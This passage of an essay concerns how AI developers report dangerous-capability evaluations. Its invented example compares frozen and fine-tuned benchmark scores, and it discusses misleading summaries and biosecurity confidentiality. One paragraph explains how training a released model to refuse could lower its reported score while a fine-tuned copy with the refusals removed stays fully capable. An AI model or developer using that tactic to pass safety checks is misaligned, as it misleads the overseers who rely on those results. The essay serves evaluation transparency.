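Two models on the same card can also get different ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol is not, while both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. The statement "GPT-6.2 is High for self-improvement" would therefore be true only of Astra.

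Reporting standards could make these details routine. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and reviews its own work against it in its full report. Under STREAM, another reporting standard, an adapted score shown next to an expert baseline would need a note that only the model had trained on similar questions.

The gpt-oss card quotes OpenAI's view that testing of open models should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. This principle doesn't cover reporting, so a developer could follow it without publishing the frozen score next to the adapted one.

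### A table with both scores

The invented example below includes the details needed to interpret both scores. A developer is considering whether to publish the weights of model M and tests it on 200 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. M refuses none of the questions.

| | Frozen | Frozen, compute-matched | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 42% | 48% | 63% |
| Standard error | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
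| Version | Release version | Release version | Release version after fine-tuning |
| Adaptation data | None | None | 5,000 similar questions from another source |
| Compute per question | One answer | Twelve answers | One answer |
| Compute for training | None | None | As much as 2,200 answers |
| Attempts allowed | One | One, chosen by a vote among the twelve | One |
| Reset | Not needed, weights fixed | Not needed, weights fixed | Not needed, weights fixed after training |

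The training uses as much compute as answering each of the 200 questions 11 times, so the control gets twelve answers per question. Giving the frozen model more compute accounts for 6 of the 21 points between the frozen and adapted scores. The other 15 come from the weight updates together with the information in the 5,000 questions, which the control never received.

The numbers that readers will compare M with need the same care.

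| Baseline | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Experts without practice | 52% | Average of 20 people on the same questions, one attempt |
| Experts with practice | 66% | Average of 8 people who first studied 300 of the training questions |
| Rival model | 55% | Frozen, one answer per question, never fine-tuned |
| Warning line for frozen scores | 50% | Set before the test, allowing 10 points for fine-tuning |
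| Warning line for adapted scores | 60% | Set before the test, for models with this kind of training |

It also matters whether a test counts towards the rating. In its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it uses to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can then see which results could have changed the rating, and it is harder for a developer to reclassify an awkward result as informational afterwards.

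A real card should also include the method used to calculate the uncertainty. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols. If the answers were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points. If a model tended to get all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the standard error would be closer to 7 points, as it would be with only 52 questions.

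### Four misleading summaries

Few people will read a table like this in full, so most decisions will depend on a summary of a sentence or two. Each summary below uses correct numbers from the example but leads someone to a bad decision.

| Summary | Wrong decision | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| "M scores 63%" | A laboratory that can't fine-tune models picks M over the rival | As released, M scores 42% and the rival 55% |
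| "M scores 42%, below its warning line" | The developer publishes the weights without further tests | Anyone could train M to score 63%, above the line for adapted models |
| "M scores 52.5% on average" | The developer lets customers fine-tune M, because 52.5% is below 60% | The fine-tuned version scores 63% |
| "M scores 63% and experts score 52%" | A company replaces the experts who check its protocols | Experts who had practised scored 66% |

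The highest score is tempting to report because it looks like the model's true potential. It is a reasonable headline figure for someone who plans to do the same fine-tuning, but the laboratory in the example would get a different score. Publishing the conditions in a table doesn't guarantee that the headline will include them, as the coverage of ARC Prize's separately labelled harness results showed.

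In the example, reporting only the frozen score is misleading because the 50% warning line for frozen scores allows for a gain of 10 points from fine-tuning, and the real gain was 21 points. A reader who saw both scores would notice that the allowance was too small. The developer should then recalculate the warning line before using it for the next model.

The average is the worst of the four, because no version of M scores 52.5%. It also lets a developer make M look safer without making fine-tuned copies any less capable. If the developer trained the released version to refuse half of the questions, the frozen score would fall to 21% and the average to 42%, but a copy with the refusals trained away could still score 63%.

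The comparison with experts is misleading because M had studied 5,000 similar questions and the experts in that sentence had studied none. With practice, the experts scored 3 points higher than M. That difference is too small to show that they are better than M, especially with only eight people, but it removes the evidence that M is better.

A fair summary can still be short. It could say that M answers 42% of the questions correctly as released and 63% after fine-tuning on 5,000 similar questions, which is slightly above the 60% threshold for adapted models. The developer should add that the 3-point margin is smaller than the standard error, but because the weights would be public, the result is a good reason to test further before release.

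### Cost, confidentiality and hazardous detail

The most practical objection to reporting both scores is that fine-tuning a large model for every test and every version would take too much money and time. Release schedules are tight. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days into that period. It would be hard to add a serious training run, and check that it worked, in that time.

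Developers don't need to adapt every model for every test. OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and only where it thought training might raise the model to High. Other developers could reserve fine-tuning for cases where a higher score would change a decision, such as whether to publish weights. For the remaining tests, using a helpful-only version removes the largest known source of error and takes little extra work if the developer already has one. A card should state which tests had no adapted run, so that readers don't take a missing score as a sign of low capability.

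Companies may also object that the details would reveal their training methods and data to competitors. This is a fair concern about a full training recipe, but most of the rows in the example would hardly help a rival lab. They cover only the number of attempts, the rough amount of compute, the general type of data and whether the weights were reset.

Outside reviewers can see details that a system card leaves out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang unpublished details of its methods and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they marked as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. One of those three was to apply best-of-N sampling to all the evaluations, from which OpenAI expected little further gain.

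Publishing rejected advice is useful because readers can judge the reasons. But an hour of questions is short for such a complicated study. The review makes a hidden mistake less likely, though readers still can't check the numbers. SecureBio's finding about refusals is better evidence that outside testing works, because OpenAI changed the model in response.

The hardest objection to answer is that describing which data and training made a model better at dangerous biology could help someone repeat the work. Wallace and colleagues decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk as long as they shared only high-level information, such as the use of reinforcement learning with a browser, and kept the fine-tuned weights private.

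Sometimes even the results are sensitive. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a passage about two experts in pandemic science who tried to get dangerous ideas from a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. It did publish the experts' overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

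If a developer publishes only its verdict, readers have to take a lot on trust, and developers can often safely publish more. Nobody can learn how to make a pathogen from a benchmark score of 63%. An attacker might infer from it that fine-tuning is worth trying, so for the most sensitive tests a developer could publish only whether each version was above or below its threshold, and give the scores to outside reviewers. Even then, the developer should report the frozen and adapted versions separately, because "below the threshold" could otherwise refer to a version that no attacker would use.
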